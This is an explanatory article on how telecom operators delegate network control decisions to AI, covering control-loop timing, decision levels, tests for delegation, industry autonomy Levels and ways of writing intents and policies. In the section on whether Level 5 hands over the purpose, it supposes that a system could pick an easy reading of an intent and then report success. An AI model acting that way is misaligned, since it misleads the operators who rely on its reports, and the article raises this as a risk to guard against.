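# Delegating Control Decisions to AI in Communication Networks

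## How a network is controlled and what it means to delegate a decision

Delegating control decisions to AI in a communication network means letting an AI system make choices that engineers used to make themselves or write down in advance as fixed rules, such as when to switch off a radio transmitter, which route traffic should take, or how to repair a fault. The operator, the company that runs the network, is still responsible for the service. People still set the system's framework, which consists of the objectives, rules, constraints and permissions within which it decides. Part of this framework comes from outside the operator, because the designers who fix how the system works before it runs include standards bodies and equipment vendors as well as the operator's own engineers.

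### The network and its control loops

*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a network into domains. The radio access network consists of base stations and their antennas. Each base station serves one or more cells, and a cell is the area that one transmitter covers on one frequency band. The transport network, mostly optical fibre and microwave links, carries traffic between the base stations and the core. The core verifies subscribers' identities, sets up connections and passes traffic on to the internet. Much of this now runs as software in data centres, which form their own domain. A management system collects measurements (counters, alarms and logs) from every domain, stores the configuration and sends out changes to the settings.

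Networks have been supervised centrally since at least 1962, when AT&T opened a Network Control Center in New York. Staff in the first such centres watched large status boards and decided when to intervene. Software later took over some of the monitoring and a few low-risk responses. It raised an alarm when a measurement crossed a threshold, but people still diagnosed the problem.

Modern automation works in control loops. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) describe the usual template as four steps around a shared store of knowledge: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The loop then measures again, so the result of one action feeds into the next decision. A script that runs at midnight regardless of traffic has no such feedback. Even when software runs the whole loop, people may still have designed its reasoning, as Belter and Głąbowski note of early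 automated systems that could run complex procedures. A fixed rule repeatedly applies a decision an engineer made once, whereas a learned model produces answers that no engineer wrote down beforehand.

### How fast the decisions fall

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes specifications for radio access networks that combine equipment and software from several suppliers, gives the clearest public account of timing. *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), the edition of the Alliance's text published by the European standards body ETSI, describes three kinds of control loop that run at the same time.

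The slowest control loop typically takes a second or more and runs in the "non-real-time RAN intelligent controller", which is part of the management system and hosts applications called rApps. The next takes between about 10 milliseconds and a second and runs in the "near-real-time" controller, which hosts applications called xApps. We call these the slower controller and the faster controller. Below 10 milliseconds, the radio node itself has to make the decisions, mainly about scheduling, which means choosing which user gets which slice of the radio channel in the next time slot.

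Where a decision should be made depends partly on how quickly it is needed. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (I et al., 2026) adds the measurements and computing it requires as factors. The slower controller can draw on the history of many cells, while the faster one uses recent data on single cells and users. Scheduling stays in the radio node because a round trip to an outside controller can take longer than the time available for the decision.

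The same article gives the example of an operator that wants a base station with a large antenna array to use less power. An application in the slower controller uses a trained model to work out how far the array can shrink while still meeting service requirements, and sends those limits down as a policy. An application in the faster controller then uses current radio measurements to pick a configuration within the limits and requests the change, which the radio node applies. Measurements of energy and service quality go back to the management system, where the operator can see what the change saved and whether the model needs an update. ETSI adds that, for any given use, the slower loop must take significantly longer than the faster one to keep the system stable. Otherwise, the slower loop could revise its limits before the faster loop had settled, and so respond to an incomplete result.

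A person cannot approve each of the faster controller's decisions before it takes effect. A loop that runs once a second, the slow end of that controller's range, produces 100 proposals a second across 100 cells. If each review takes ten seconds, the operator needs 1,000 reviewers working at once, and every approval still arrives nine seconds late. If the loop runs every 10 milliseconds, the same cells produce 10,000 proposals a second. The decision also gets only part of each interval. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of language-based decision systems in network control, that collecting the data, communicating, waiting, acting and observing the result all draw on the same time budget. People can instead set rules beforehand for what a fast loop may do and examine afterwards what it did.

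Waiting in a queue can also make software miss its deadline. In one test by Li and colleagues, a system met a ten-second budget for every request when handling them one at a time, but for none when they arrived at about five a second and queued. Of the 139 groups of papers in their review, 50 claimed that a system fitted a control loop or time budget, but only four supported the claim with measurements that matched it. Published claims that an AI system is fast enough for a given loop are therefore worth checking.

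Many network decisions are much slower than this, including those in the running example, whose figures are illustrative. An operator has 100 cells in a town. Forty provide basic coverage and always stay on. The other sixty add capacity over the same area, and most of them serve hardly anyone between midnight and six in the morning. During those hours, an application in the slower controller decides every 15 minutes whether each of the sixty should be on or off. That makes 24 rounds and 1,440 choices a night. An engineer could make these choices by hand, since at ten seconds each they would take ten minutes out of every fifteen. If the operator delegates them, it does so because the engineer's time costs more than it is worth or because the system chooses better, not because a person would be too slow.

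### Kinds of decider

A decider is whoever or whatever makes a given choice. Apart from a person, it can take four forms in a network.

A fixed rule maps conditions to actions. *Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* (2025) pairs one with other methods to decide when cells should sleep. Under this rule, a cell with no connected users goes to sleep unless it has just come on and a protection timer is still running. A small cell with users may also go to sleep if it is using less than 50% of its downlink capacity and every user can move to a neighbouring cell that is also below 50% and whose signal reaches that user at a power above −110 dBm. Any engineer can read the rule and predict what it will do, but it includes no check on whether 50% is still the right threshold.

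An optimiser searches for the best combination of settings, given a mathematical model of the network and a list of constraints. Sixty cells that can each be on or off allow 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. Good solvers do not try them all, but the computation still grows with the number of cells. *Green O-RAN Operation* (2025) accepts that optimisation saves energy, but argues for a learned alternative because optimisation becomes slow as base stations and objectives multiply. Zhang and colleagues, however, observe that for some tasks an optimiser is easier to audit than a learned model and respects constraints better.

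A learned policy gets its mapping from data. In *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints*, Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues (2026) built one close to the running example, using a month of records from a European operator that covered 70 5G cells on 24 sites. Every 15 minutes, a small neural network receives the past two and a half hours of load on a 5G cell and the 4G cells beside it, and the data rate that the 4G cells must still deliver if they take over the traffic. It returns a probability that the 5G cell has to stay on. The cell stays on if this probability reaches a threshold and goes off otherwise, so a lower threshold is more cautious. For a required rate of 10 megabits a second, with wrong switch-offs limited to 5% of the cases in which the cell should have stayed on, the threshold was about 0.2.

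A language-model agent takes a request in ordinary words, consults data and software tools, and works out a series of steps. *The LLM as a Network Operator* (2025), which describes a vision and not a deployed product, gives the example of an operator asking for lower energy use in the downtown sector between midnight and six. Such a request, which states the wanted result but not the steps to reach it, is called an intent. These agents are slow. *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales* (2026) cites round trips of 1 to 12 seconds for one system connected to real base-station software, and 11.8 seconds for another to process a single intent, so both belong in the slower controller. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a survey, reaches the same general conclusion: smaller models answer faster but lose accuracy, and they still struggle once prompt-building, tool calls and network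 traffic are counted. *EvoRIC* (2026) instead proposes a small fine-tuned language model inside the faster controller that would answer in under a second. The model's own computing time may well fit that limit, but the other steps of the loop have to fit within the same second.

Real designs mix these forms. In *ONDT* (2026), a test platform that emulates the radio network, a learned model decides when to switch a capacity cell off, and a simple check on users' data rates switches it back on. The combination saved about 35% of energy on average but raised the share of cases with too low a data rate by three to four percentage points. The paper presents this as a demonstration of the platform and does not evaluate the model in detail.

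A system's authority to act alone has little to do with how sophisticated its reasoning is, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately treat the two separately. For example, a language model that drafts configuration changes for engineers to approve uses sophisticated reasoning but has almost no authority. A simple rule that puts idle cells to sleep without human approval has full authority over a small matter.

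### Five levels of decision

"The AI decides about the cells" can mean very different things. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) provides terms to distinguish them. The paper covers computer systems in general, with examples such as memory caches and databases, but its scheme also applies to networks, with one reservation discussed below.

The basic unit is the decision point, which Tan writes as a triple *d = (X, I, J)*, where *X* is the set of options, *I* is the information available when the choice is made, and *J* is the criterion that scores an option. A decider is any mapping from *I* to *X*. For one cell at 02:15, *X* is "on" or "off", *I* is the recent load on that cell and its neighbours, and *J* rewards saved energy and penalises poor service. *J* also depends on the traffic that actually arrives, which the decider cannot know, so a choice that is sensible given the information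 can still turn out badly.

In Tan's terms, one decision point dominates another if its outcome determines the other's options, information or criterion. For example, a decision that the application may not touch the forty coverage cells removes those cells from every later choice. Sorting decisions in this order gives five levels, with purpose at the top. Tan grades the other four by when they become fixed, how often they occur, how long they take and how much depends on each one.

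| Level | Becomes fixed | Frequency | Time to decide | Stakes of one decision | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | – | – | – | – | Save energy at night while customers can still call and use data as usual |
| Design | at design time | rare | months | extreme | The application sees cell loads and may switch only the sixty capacity cells |
| Implementation | when the software is built | low | days | high | A learned model fills the role, and not a fixed rule |
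| Policy | at configuration | medium | milliseconds to hours | medium | The model's trained parameters and its switch-off threshold |
| Single action | during operation | extreme | nanoseconds to milliseconds | tiny | Cell 37 goes off from 02:15 to 02:30 |

Further down the table, decisions become more frequent and their stakes fall. Tan concludes that computationally heavy deciders, such as large AI models, belong where decisions are few, and that lightweight compiled code should make the single actions. This is convincing for radio scheduling but fits the running example less well, because a choice every 15 minutes leaves ample time for a neural network to run. A single action can also have high stakes. If the coverage cell underneath has just failed, switching off cell 37 could leave a street without emergency calls. An operator therefore has to judge the frequency and stakes of its own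 decisions rather than assume they match Tan's bottom row.

Tan concedes that the line between implementation and policy is partly a matter of convention. A threshold in a settings file belongs to policy, while the same number written into the program belongs to implementation, because changing it means changing code. Designers can therefore put the numbers that go out of date fastest where they are easiest to change. Reiss and colleagues did something similar within the policy level. Their earlier method needed a separately trained model for each required data rate. The newer one uses a single model and a table of thresholds, so an operator that wants stricter service can look up a different threshold without retraining the model.

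The top of the scheme is also inconsistent, because Tan lists the promised level of service once under design and elsewhere under purpose. This matters little here, since Tan reserves both the purpose and the design's objectives and inviolable limits for people.

### Making the choice and changing how it is made

For each decision point, Tan asks separately who makes the choice and who may change the decider. The power to change the decider is revision authority. Tan also grades whole systems by the highest level that an AI may revise without human help.

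In the running example, the learned model can make all 1,440 choices a night without approval and still have no revision authority. It cannot change its own parameters or threshold, because engineers retrain and configure it. It cannot replace itself with a different kind of decider, though the operator can restore the fixed rule tomorrow. It also cannot add a coverage cell to its list or decide that energy matters more than service. People have delegated every decision about single actions to the model, but none of the decisions at the four levels above.

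The study by Reiss and colleagues illustrates this division with real data. They trained their model on two weeks of records, used a third week to set the thresholds, and tested it on a fourth. During the test week, the model made an on/off choice for 70 cells every 15 minutes, some 47,000 choices in all. It achieved 63 to 96% of the savings of an ideal strategy that never switches off a cell wrongly, depending on how strict the service requirements were. No real cells were switched off, and the ideal strategy was calculated by estimating from load what data rate the 4G cells would have provided. The rate of wrong switch-offs stayed close to the chosen limits but exceeded them in several cases. The model could not correct this because its thresholds came from the week before and it had no means of resetting them. Reiss and colleagues call for retraining, and they expect the need to grow as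 5G traffic increases and the training data ages, a process known as drift. People who keep revision authority therefore have to notice when the limits no longer hold.

The reverse arrangement is also possible. In *The LLM as a Network Operator*, the language model writes the energy-saving policy, and conventional applications in the faster controller carry it out. The model takes none of the individual actions, but it holds revision authority over the policy that produces all of them. Two pieces of ordinary software can have the same relationship. *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026) describes a pair of applications in which the slower one sets the thresholds that the faster one uses to switch cells. The paper tests the pair on commercial controllers with an emulated radio network and an operator's data.

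Tan goes further and holds that a decider without revision authority has no autonomy. This is more a definition than a finding, and the telecom industry uses a different one. Its autonomy Levels, from 0 to 5, rate a system by how many operating tasks it performs instead of people. The cell-switching model could rank high on that scale and still have no autonomy under Tan's definition. A customer whose connection fails at 02:20 has good reason to care who made the decision, regardless of who may retrain the model next month. An exact statement of what an operator has delegated needs to include who makes the decision, who may revise how it is made, and whether a person must approve the action first.

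A description of delegation also needs to specify which people keep control, since "people" may mean the vendor. In earlier self-optimising networks, as Chih-Lin I and colleagues describe them, the operator typically set performance targets, while the algorithm for meeting them was part of the equipment supplier's software. The operator could change the targets but had little say over the method. O-RAN controllers were meant to give operators that say by letting them install or replace an algorithm independently of the base-station software. Operators can do this only to the extent that the radio equipment exposes the measurements and controls the new algorithm needs.

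## Choosing which decisions the system may take

An operator can delegate single actions and keep the policy and design decisions behind them, so it has to choose case by case which decisions to delegate. One way to do this is to list the decision points, describe each one, test whether a system could safely make that decision, and then assign an authority for it.

### Listing and describing the decisions

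Engineers listing the decisions can easily miss some, because visible actions such as switching off a cell come to mind first. Before that happens, someone has already decided which measurements to collect, what load counts as light and how far ahead to predict. A mistake in any of these decisions affects every later action. A standard list of operating tasks, such as the ten described later, helps engineers find these less visible decisions.

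For each decision point, the description records the three parts of Tan's definition: the options, the available information and the criterion. It also records who decides now, how often, by what deadline, and who may change the decider. Writing this down can stop a delegation before testing starts. Suppose one engineer accepts slow video at three in the morning to save energy and another does not. They then have no common criterion for judging whether a system decides well.

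### Six tests

The tests cover how much harm a wrong choice would do, how many users it would affect, whether the operator could undo it, how much time there is, how well the operator understands the situation, and whether anyone would notice a mistake. They are a working checklist, not an industry standard, and careful engineers may rate the same decision differently.

Total harm depends on how often the system decides and how much damage each error does. If the application gets 1% of its 1,440 nightly choices wrong, it makes about 14 errors a night and 430 a month. The number of users affected matters separately because errors can occur at the same time. A faulty load reading for one cell affects one street, whereas a badly chosen threshold affects all sixty cells every night.

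Undoing an action does not always undo its consequences. The operator can switch cell 37 back on, but that does not help someone whose call for an ambulance failed while it was off. Some actions also make themselves hard to reverse. If a routing change cuts the management system off from the routers, an engineer may have to drive to the site to undo it.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve each one, but that does not make them safe to delegate. When such a decision is too dangerous to leave to a learned model, engineers can still write a fixed rule in advance or remove the dangerous option.

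The operator's knowledge includes its data and its understanding of what an action will do. Michael Hanson, a director at the US operator Verizon, says in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* that not all teams have data good enough for their own part of the network. Susan White of the software supplier Netcracker says in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) that if an operator's equipment inventories disagree, its AI agents will work from incorrect information. Even accurate records can leave out the conditions that matter for a decision. For example, a model trained on a month of ordinary nights learns little about the night of a festival.

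The last test is easy to forget. A low error count is weak evidence that the system works if the operator cannot see some type of error. For example, after a cell is switched off, the network can measure slower connections on the remaining cells. But a phone that has lost its signal altogether sends no measurement at the time, so the counters look much the same as if its owner were asleep.

Good results on five tests do not make up for a terrible one on the sixth, but that result shows the engineers what to change. They can remove an option, shorten the time an action lasts, limit how many cells may be off at once, or add a measurement, and then test the narrower decision again. Excluding the forty coverage cells is one such change.

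### Assigning an authority

Zhang and colleagues distinguish five degrees of delegation, which give the operator something more exact to assign than "automated" or "manual".

- Under manual operation, the system may supply information or scripts, but people select and approve every substantive action.
- With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and a person approves it before it happens.
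- Under supervised control, the system handles routine cases within limits and passes unusual, ambiguous or high-risk ones to people.
- Under high delegation, it acts across a broader scope without approval for each action, still within explicit limits.
- A self-governing network plans, acts and adapts its own strategies within a declared area of operation, under high-level human intent.

The table applies the six tests to ten decisions. The ratings are illustrative and would change with the network. "Approval first" means a human in the loop.

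| Decision | Time available | Harm if wrong | Users affected | Can the operator undo it? | Operator's knowledge | Would anyone notice? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which user gets the next radio time slot | Under 10 milliseconds | A brief delay | A few | Yes, in the next slots | Good: fresh measurements | Yes, in data rates | High delegation |
| Switch one capacity cell off for 15 minutes | Minutes | Slow data, rarely a failed call | Dozens | The action yes, a failed call no | Good on ordinary nights | Partly | Supervised control |
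| Change the switch-off threshold for all sixty cells | Days | Slow data night after night | Thousands | Yes | Fair: recent weeks only | Slowly | Approval first |
| Choose which cells must always stay on | Months | Streets without emergency calls | Thousands | The list yes, a failed call no | Fair: coverage maps miss gaps | Perhaps only in an emergency | Manual operation |
| Tilt an antenna remotely | Minutes to hours | A new weak spot | Hundreds | Yes | Fair: neighbouring cells interact | Within hours | Supervised control, in a narrow range |
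| Route traffic around a broken link | Under a second to seconds | Congestion elsewhere | Thousands | Yes | Good: the links are known | At once | High delegation, among routes checked beforehand |
| Restart a faulty base station | Minutes | A local outage | Hundreds | Usually | Good for familiar faults | At once | Supervised control |
| Change the core's configuration across a region | Hours to days | A widespread outage | Millions | Not if it cuts remote access | Limited: a laboratory is not the live network | At once, but too late | Approval first |
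| Which calls to admit to a full cell | Under a second | A blocked emergency call | A few | No | Good: the type of call is known | Not always | Fixed rule for emergency calls, high delegation for the rest |
| How much service quality to give up for saved energy | Months | Poor service for a long time | Everyone | Slowly | Data alone cannot settle it | Slowly, through complaints | Manual operation |

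Scheduling is the fastest of these decisions and among the safest to delegate, because each error is tiny and the next time slot can correct it. People should decide which cells stay always on, since they can take months to choose and a mistake might go unnoticed until someone could not make an emergency call. A system can still take some decisions that could cause serious harm, such as routing around a broken link, provided that engineers have checked the available routes beforehand.

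The energy application appears in four rows, with three different levels of authority. It switches individual cells under supervision and may propose a new threshold, but people choose the always-on cells and decide what saved energy is worth. An operator that approved the application as a single item would have to give it the same authority over all four decisions.

An action and its opposite can also require different authority. Needlessly waking a capacity cell wastes some electricity, while needlessly switching one off may leave someone without a connection. The operator can therefore let any engineer, simple rule or alarm wake a cell, but let only the application switch one off. Authority can depend on conditions too. For example, the operator can limit the application to making proposals on the night of a festival.

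Some operators already delegate actions from the middle of the table. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that, according to T-Mobile's technology chief, the company's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a January 2026 storm that cut power to more than a million customers. The figure shows the scale of the delegation but not how many of the adjustments helped.

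Operators seem to start where automation pays. The IBM Institute for Business Value reports that they choose by return on investment, risk and the readiness of their data. In the same report, Roberto Kung of Orange says the company decides the right level of automation for each domain and sees no sense in forcing a high one everywhere. The *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, recommends comparing the cost and labour involved, the effect on cybersecurity operations and technical feasibility. These criteria are reasonable for deciding where to spend money first, but neither list includes reversibility or the chance of noticing a mistake, and a decision that promises large savings can still fail on both.

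Verizon's approach comes closer to the tests. Hanson says the company keeps people in the loop for decisions whose outcome is not yet predictable, and automates an action, with monitoring, once measurements show that it consistently gives the right result. An operator can thus extend the system's initial authority as testing and operation provide more evidence.

### Who does what at each autonomy Level

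3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks, has a scale for describing how much a system does. The scale is set out in technical specification TS 28.100, published in Europe as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024). It sorts the work of running a network into five categories.

Intent handling means translating an operator's or customer's intent into detailed operations or control information, and later reporting whether the network has fulfilled it. Awareness means collecting and preparing data. Analysis means finding or predicting problems and recommending what to do. Decision means evaluating the recommendations and choosing an operation, and execution means carrying it out. In the table, "shared" means people and the system do the task together, and "people" includes people working with software tools.

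| Autonomy Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling | Control information people specify for network optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People | None: people do every task themselves |
| 1 | Shared | Shared | People | People | People | Which settings to apply and which data to collect |
| 2 | System | Shared | Shared | People | People | Which data to collect, and how to recognise, classify and explain a problem |
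| 3 | System | System | Shared | Shared | People | How to explain and predict problems, and how to devise and choose solutions |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Shared | How to translate an intent and judge whether the network has met it |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System | None: the system generates it |

Control information is whatever people can write as rules or policies to guide the system in a task. The specification lists ten tasks for network optimisation, lettered A to J. Task A turns an intent into control information for the other tasks, and Task B checks whether the network has met the intent. Task C collects data. Five analysis tasks follow: D identifies problems, E predicts deterioration, F sorts problems into types such as weak coverage or high load, G finds the root cause, and H proposes solutions. Task I chooses a solution and Task J applies it.

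At autonomy Level 1, the system performs part of C, and performs J with settings that people specify. At Level 2 it starts to perform D, F and G, collects the full range of data and takes over J completely. (Execution is labelled "Task I" in the text here, evidently a slip for J, since Task I is also left with people.) At Level 3 it starts to perform E, H and I, all under rules that people supply, and performs C, D and F in full. At Level 4 it takes on A and B, still under human instructions, and performs E, G, H and I in full. At Level 5 it performs every task in all scenarios.

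The running example might work as follows at each autonomy level. At Level 1, an engineer decides to switch off cells 37 and 41 at half past midnight, and the system sends the commands. At Level 2, the engineer defines what counts as a lightly used cell and the system finds the cells that fit, but the engineer still chooses which ones to switch off. At Level 3, the engineer sets a threshold and the system chooses the cells. At Level 4, the operator asks for a 10% cut in night-time energy use without increasing the number of slow connections, and the system sets the threshold using instructions that people wrote for turning such requests into settings. At Level 5, the system also writes those instructions.

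The application described so far, with a threshold that engineers set, is therefore at about autonomy Level 3. Moving to Level 4 is a larger change than one or two extra tasks suggest, because Task A produces the rules that govern the other tasks, so whoever performs it sets the policy. Up to Level 3, a person does this. From Level 4, the system has some authority to revise its own policy, and at Level 5 it also controls how it arrives at that policy.

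An autonomy Level only partly shows how much authority a system has, because ETSI does not specify how people and the system work together on a shared task. At Level 3, "shared" decision-making could mean that an engineer approves every switch-off, or it could mean more delegation, with the system acting alone at night and the engineer taking over by day. The specification also sets out what the management interfaces must let people supply at Levels 1 to 3, but it adds no requirements for Level 4, where the system starts to write policy.

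Under a note to the scale, a human-reviewed decision takes precedence over a conflicting decision from the system at every Level. This protects the operator only when someone has reviewed the matter, so it does not help on a night when nobody is checking.

### One number for a whole network

TM Forum's scale divides the five kinds of task between people and systems in the same way as 3GPP's. However, 3GPP counts both rule-based automatic control and machine learning as means of autonomy, while TM Forum holds that autonomy Level 4 requires AI. TM Forum also states explicitly that AI sets policy at Level 4, by generating the rules the network uses to optimise itself.

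TM Forum scores network autonomy one scenario at a time. A scenario combines an operating process with a part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network. The score is based on a questionnaire the operator answers about the tasks in that scenario. An operator can therefore reach Level 4 in energy saving while engineers still plan every software upgrade by hand. Only Level 5 requires the system to cover all scenarios.

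TM Forum describes a Level 4 system for saving energy in the radio network as one that turns a business intent into an energy-saving policy, predicts the daily rise and fall in traffic, generates and applies a plan, and adjusts its own thresholds by machine learning. In the older process, experts study past traffic, write the plan and revise it periodically. The Level 4 target for fault management is less sweeping, since the system should process at least 90% of case types automatically but people still review high-risk commands and certain repairs. Level 4 can therefore include human approval before some of the most dangerous actions.

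3GPP also allows separate ratings for different scenarios and parts of the network. It describes a network's overall Level as a comprehensive reflection of these ratings, but gives no formula. An average would hide large differences, since an operator averaging about 2.7 could be at autonomy Level 4 for energy saving, Level 3 for fault repair and Level 1 for software upgrades.

Zhang and colleagues object more fundamentally to the single scale, arguing that control systems have improved unevenly, so even one system needs a profile rather than a rank. Their profile has five axes: how a system decides, how its behaviour adapts, what it knows, how much authority it has, and how people exchange information with it. The degrees of delegation used above form the fourth axis. They say TM Forum's Levels describe that axis coarsely and cover the others only partly or by implication.

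Three systems illustrate the idea: a conventional alarm system, the traffic controller of B4 (the network that connects Google's data centres), and a language-model assistant that drafts configuration changes.

| System | Deciding | Adapting | Knowledge | Delegation | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm system | Fixed thresholds | Manual changes only | Measurements and a basic picture of the current state | Manual operation or approval first | Central tools |
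| Google's B4 | Optimisation against explicit objectives | Adjustable settings | Models of how the network behaves | Supervised control | Central tools and software interfaces |
| Language-model assistant | Learned from data | Not rated | Documents, past incidents and other outside knowledge | Manual operation or approval first | Conversation |

The language-model assistant draws on broader knowledge than B4, so a single scale of sophistication would rank it higher, even though only B4 can change the network on its own. A higher position on an axis is also not always better. Zhang and colleagues note that an interface accepting only precise, machine-checkable intents may be safer than a conversation when a request is ambiguous.

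Zhang and colleagues call their framework diagnostic, and assigning a position in a profile, such as "supervised control", is a judgement with no test that two assessors could repeat. The profile also describes the system more than the decision. Of two systems with identical profiles, one could control a street's spare capacity and the other a country's core network, and the operator would have good reason to trust them differently. The operator has to use the six tests to assess harm, reversibility and the number of users.

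One of their conclusions that helps with those tests is that giving a system more authority requires stronger evidence that its reasoning, adaptation and knowledge are adequate for the task. Being able to verify or reverse an action cannot substitute for missing knowledge. In the running example, a quick way to wake cells does not justify letting the application control them on festival night with a model that has only seen ordinary nights, because its mistakes would keep affecting customers before they were discovered.

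### Does autonomy Level 5 hand over the purpose?

At autonomy Level 5 on both industry scales, the system handles intent. Tan holds that people must keep control of the system's purpose, and of the objectives and inviolable limits in its design. If intent and purpose are the same thing, the industry is aiming to give the system control that Tan reserves for people.

In 3GPP's text, an intent is not the same as a purpose. The intent comes "from operator or customer" at every Level, and the system takes over translating it and judging the result. The specification's examples of intents are concrete, such as network targets for a particular area or a shorter response time for repairing faults. A purpose is the reason for setting such targets, and the operator can use it to recognise that a target was wrong. Suppose the operator asks for a 20% cut in the sixty cells' night-time energy use, with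 no more than 1% of connections below a given data rate. The system achieves this, but the slow 1% belong to the night staff of a hospital. The system has met the intent without serving its purpose, which was to save energy while customers could use the network as usual.

TM Forum uses the word "intent" more broadly. Its blueprint equates intents with customers' business goals and distinguishes between business, service and resource intents. A business intent can come close to a purpose, but people still supply it. Zhang and colleagues' self-governing network also works under high-level human intent. The system does not choose the network's purpose in any of these accounts.

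Disagreement remains further down, over Tan's objectives and limits. When an intent is vague, translating it means deciding part of what the operator wants. "Use data as usual" could mean the same speed as during the day or only enough for messages. At autonomy Level 4, people specify how to translate such phrases. At Level 5, the system generates the rules for both translating the request and judging success, so it could choose an interpretation that is easy to satisfy and then report that it had fulfilled the request. This could happen without any bad intention if nobody checked the translation rule. 3GPP's version for fault management goes furthest, because its Level 5 operates without any control information defined by people, though they may supervise if they wish.

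Conflicting intents raise the same difficulty. A business customer may want a guaranteed data rate in a district where the operator wants to save energy. Someone has to decide which aim comes first, and that is hard to separate from deciding the network's purpose. The ten optimisation tasks do not include a separate one for ranking intents.

Whether autonomy Level 5 violates Tan's rule therefore depends on how much the people writing the intent leave open. If they specify an exact target, fixed limits and an agreed order of priority, the system mainly has technical work to do, but if they write only "save energy but keep customers happy", it has to choose the objective itself. Tan's position is stronger in the second case, because customers and regulators will hold the operator to a standard of service that the operator never chose.

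### Where operators say they are

Most operators are still far from autonomy Level 5. The usual source for operators' autonomy levels is TM Forum's surveys, which are small. *A regional guide to autonomous networks* draws on 141 individuals at operators, surveyed up to April 2025, and the 2026 edition, *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, draws on 125 individuals at 80 companies. Fierce Network reports that 21% of the 2026 respondents said their company operated at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. According to the 2026 edition, most operators are between Levels 2 and 3.

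The increase is too small to show progress. Two percentage points of 125 respondents is two or three people, and some respondents came from the same company.

In a larger survey in 2025, the IBM Institute for Business Value and TM Forum asked 200 telecom executives in the US, the UK, Germany, India, Singapore and Australia: "How would you classify your organization's current autonomous network maturity level today?" The average answer was 1.9. About 22% chose Level 3, 6% chose Level 4 and nobody chose Level 5. Asked about 2028, 22% expected to be at Level 4 and 4% at Level 5.

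Bain & Company's *Accelerating Autonomous Networks* finds that 20% of operators report autonomy Level 4 or 5, compared with 6% in IBM's survey. Bain's figure refers to selected domains, while IBM asked about the whole organisation, so an operator with one highly automated domain could count towards Bain's figure but not IBM's. A study by the consultancy Accenture, which Fierce Network cites, puts 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, against about 40% in IBM's survey, and is harder to reconcile with the others.

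These answers all depend on who does the rating. At a 2026 industry conference in London, operators announced scores such as 3.4 and 3.7, but executives of Blue Planet told Fierce Network that public claims were inflated. One of them, Kailem Anderson, said a very large North American carrier had privately rated itself between Levels 1 and 2. Blue Planet sells automation software and has an interest in telling operators that they are behind, and the carrier is anonymous, so this alone would be weak evidence.

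People with less to gain from the charge have said similar things. Qian Bing, a research director at the operator China Telecom, predicted that every operator would rate itself at autonomy Level 4 by 2025 unless someone outside reviewed the result. His prediction appears in TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, which also describes a 2024 trial in which two dozen operators scored their fault management. The first results showed that the questionnaires needed refinement before anyone could compare the scores. TM Forum then issued standard versions for the radio and core networks. Even so, its 2026 survey report found the assessment tool too subjective and too high-level, according to Fierce Network. Many published Levels are probably too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

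The disagreement is partly about definitions. Gabriele Di Piazza, also of Blue Planet, argues that automating one function is not autonomy Level 4, which he says must span planning, delivery and assurance across the network. Under TM Forum's rules, one scenario is enough for a score. The Danish operator TDC NET and its supplier Ericsson, for example, hold a TM Forum certificate at Level 4 for energy efficiency in the radio network. Their system cut the energy needed to carry a gigabyte by about 5%, according to the IBM Institute for Business Value, so a high Level does not necessarily bring a large benefit. The certificate covers only that process and does not specify who approves a configuration change in TDC NET's core.

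## Writing the objectives, rules and constraints

After deciding how much authority a system gets, people have to write down what they want from it. They can do this in five forms, each leaving a different part of the choice to the system. Most frameworks combine several.

| Form | In the running example | What the system still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Save energy at night while customers can use the network as usual | What "as usual" means in numbers, and everything that follows from it |
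| A1 policy | For users in group 12, avoid cell 37 | Which other cell each phone uses, and when keeping a connection justifies an exception |
| Objective function | Kilowatt-hours saved, minus five for each dropped connection | Which cells to switch off, and how many dropped connections to accept at that price |
| Hard constraint | The forty coverage cells stay on | Anything that respects the limit |
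| Permission | The application may switch the sixty capacity cells between midnight and six | Whether and when to do so |

### Intents and A1 policies

An intent is usually defined as a set of goals and outcomes, without the steps to reach them. This definition comes from RFC 9315, *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), a document by an internet research group that is not a standard. The document gives the example of an operator that wants to use the network as fully as possible, even if service suffers somewhat, unless service levels have deteriorated by 20% or more from their historical mean. The operator has stated a result and a trade-off, and the system has to work out the routes.

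An instruction to raise an alert whenever a link's load passes a threshold is a rule, not an intent. It specifies what to do and when, but not the outcome the engineer wanted. Without that outcome, the system has no basis for prioritizing one conflicting rule over another, so a person or some separate logic has to resolve the conflict. Clemm and colleagues describe the move from rules to intents as a "transfer of reasoning/rationality from the human" to the system.

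An A1 policy is much narrower. A1 is the interface through which the slower controller sends guidance to the faster one, and ETSI's *A1 interface* (2025) defines the format of the messages. Each policy has a scope, such as a group of users or a list of cells, and one or more statements that set a target or express a preference about a resource. For choosing cells, there are four preferences:

- SHALL means select the cell even if this puts the connection at risk.
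- PREFER means favour the cell even if its signal is not the best, provided that the connection is safe.
- AVOID means do not select the cell unless the connection is at risk.
- FORBID means do not select the cell under any conditions.

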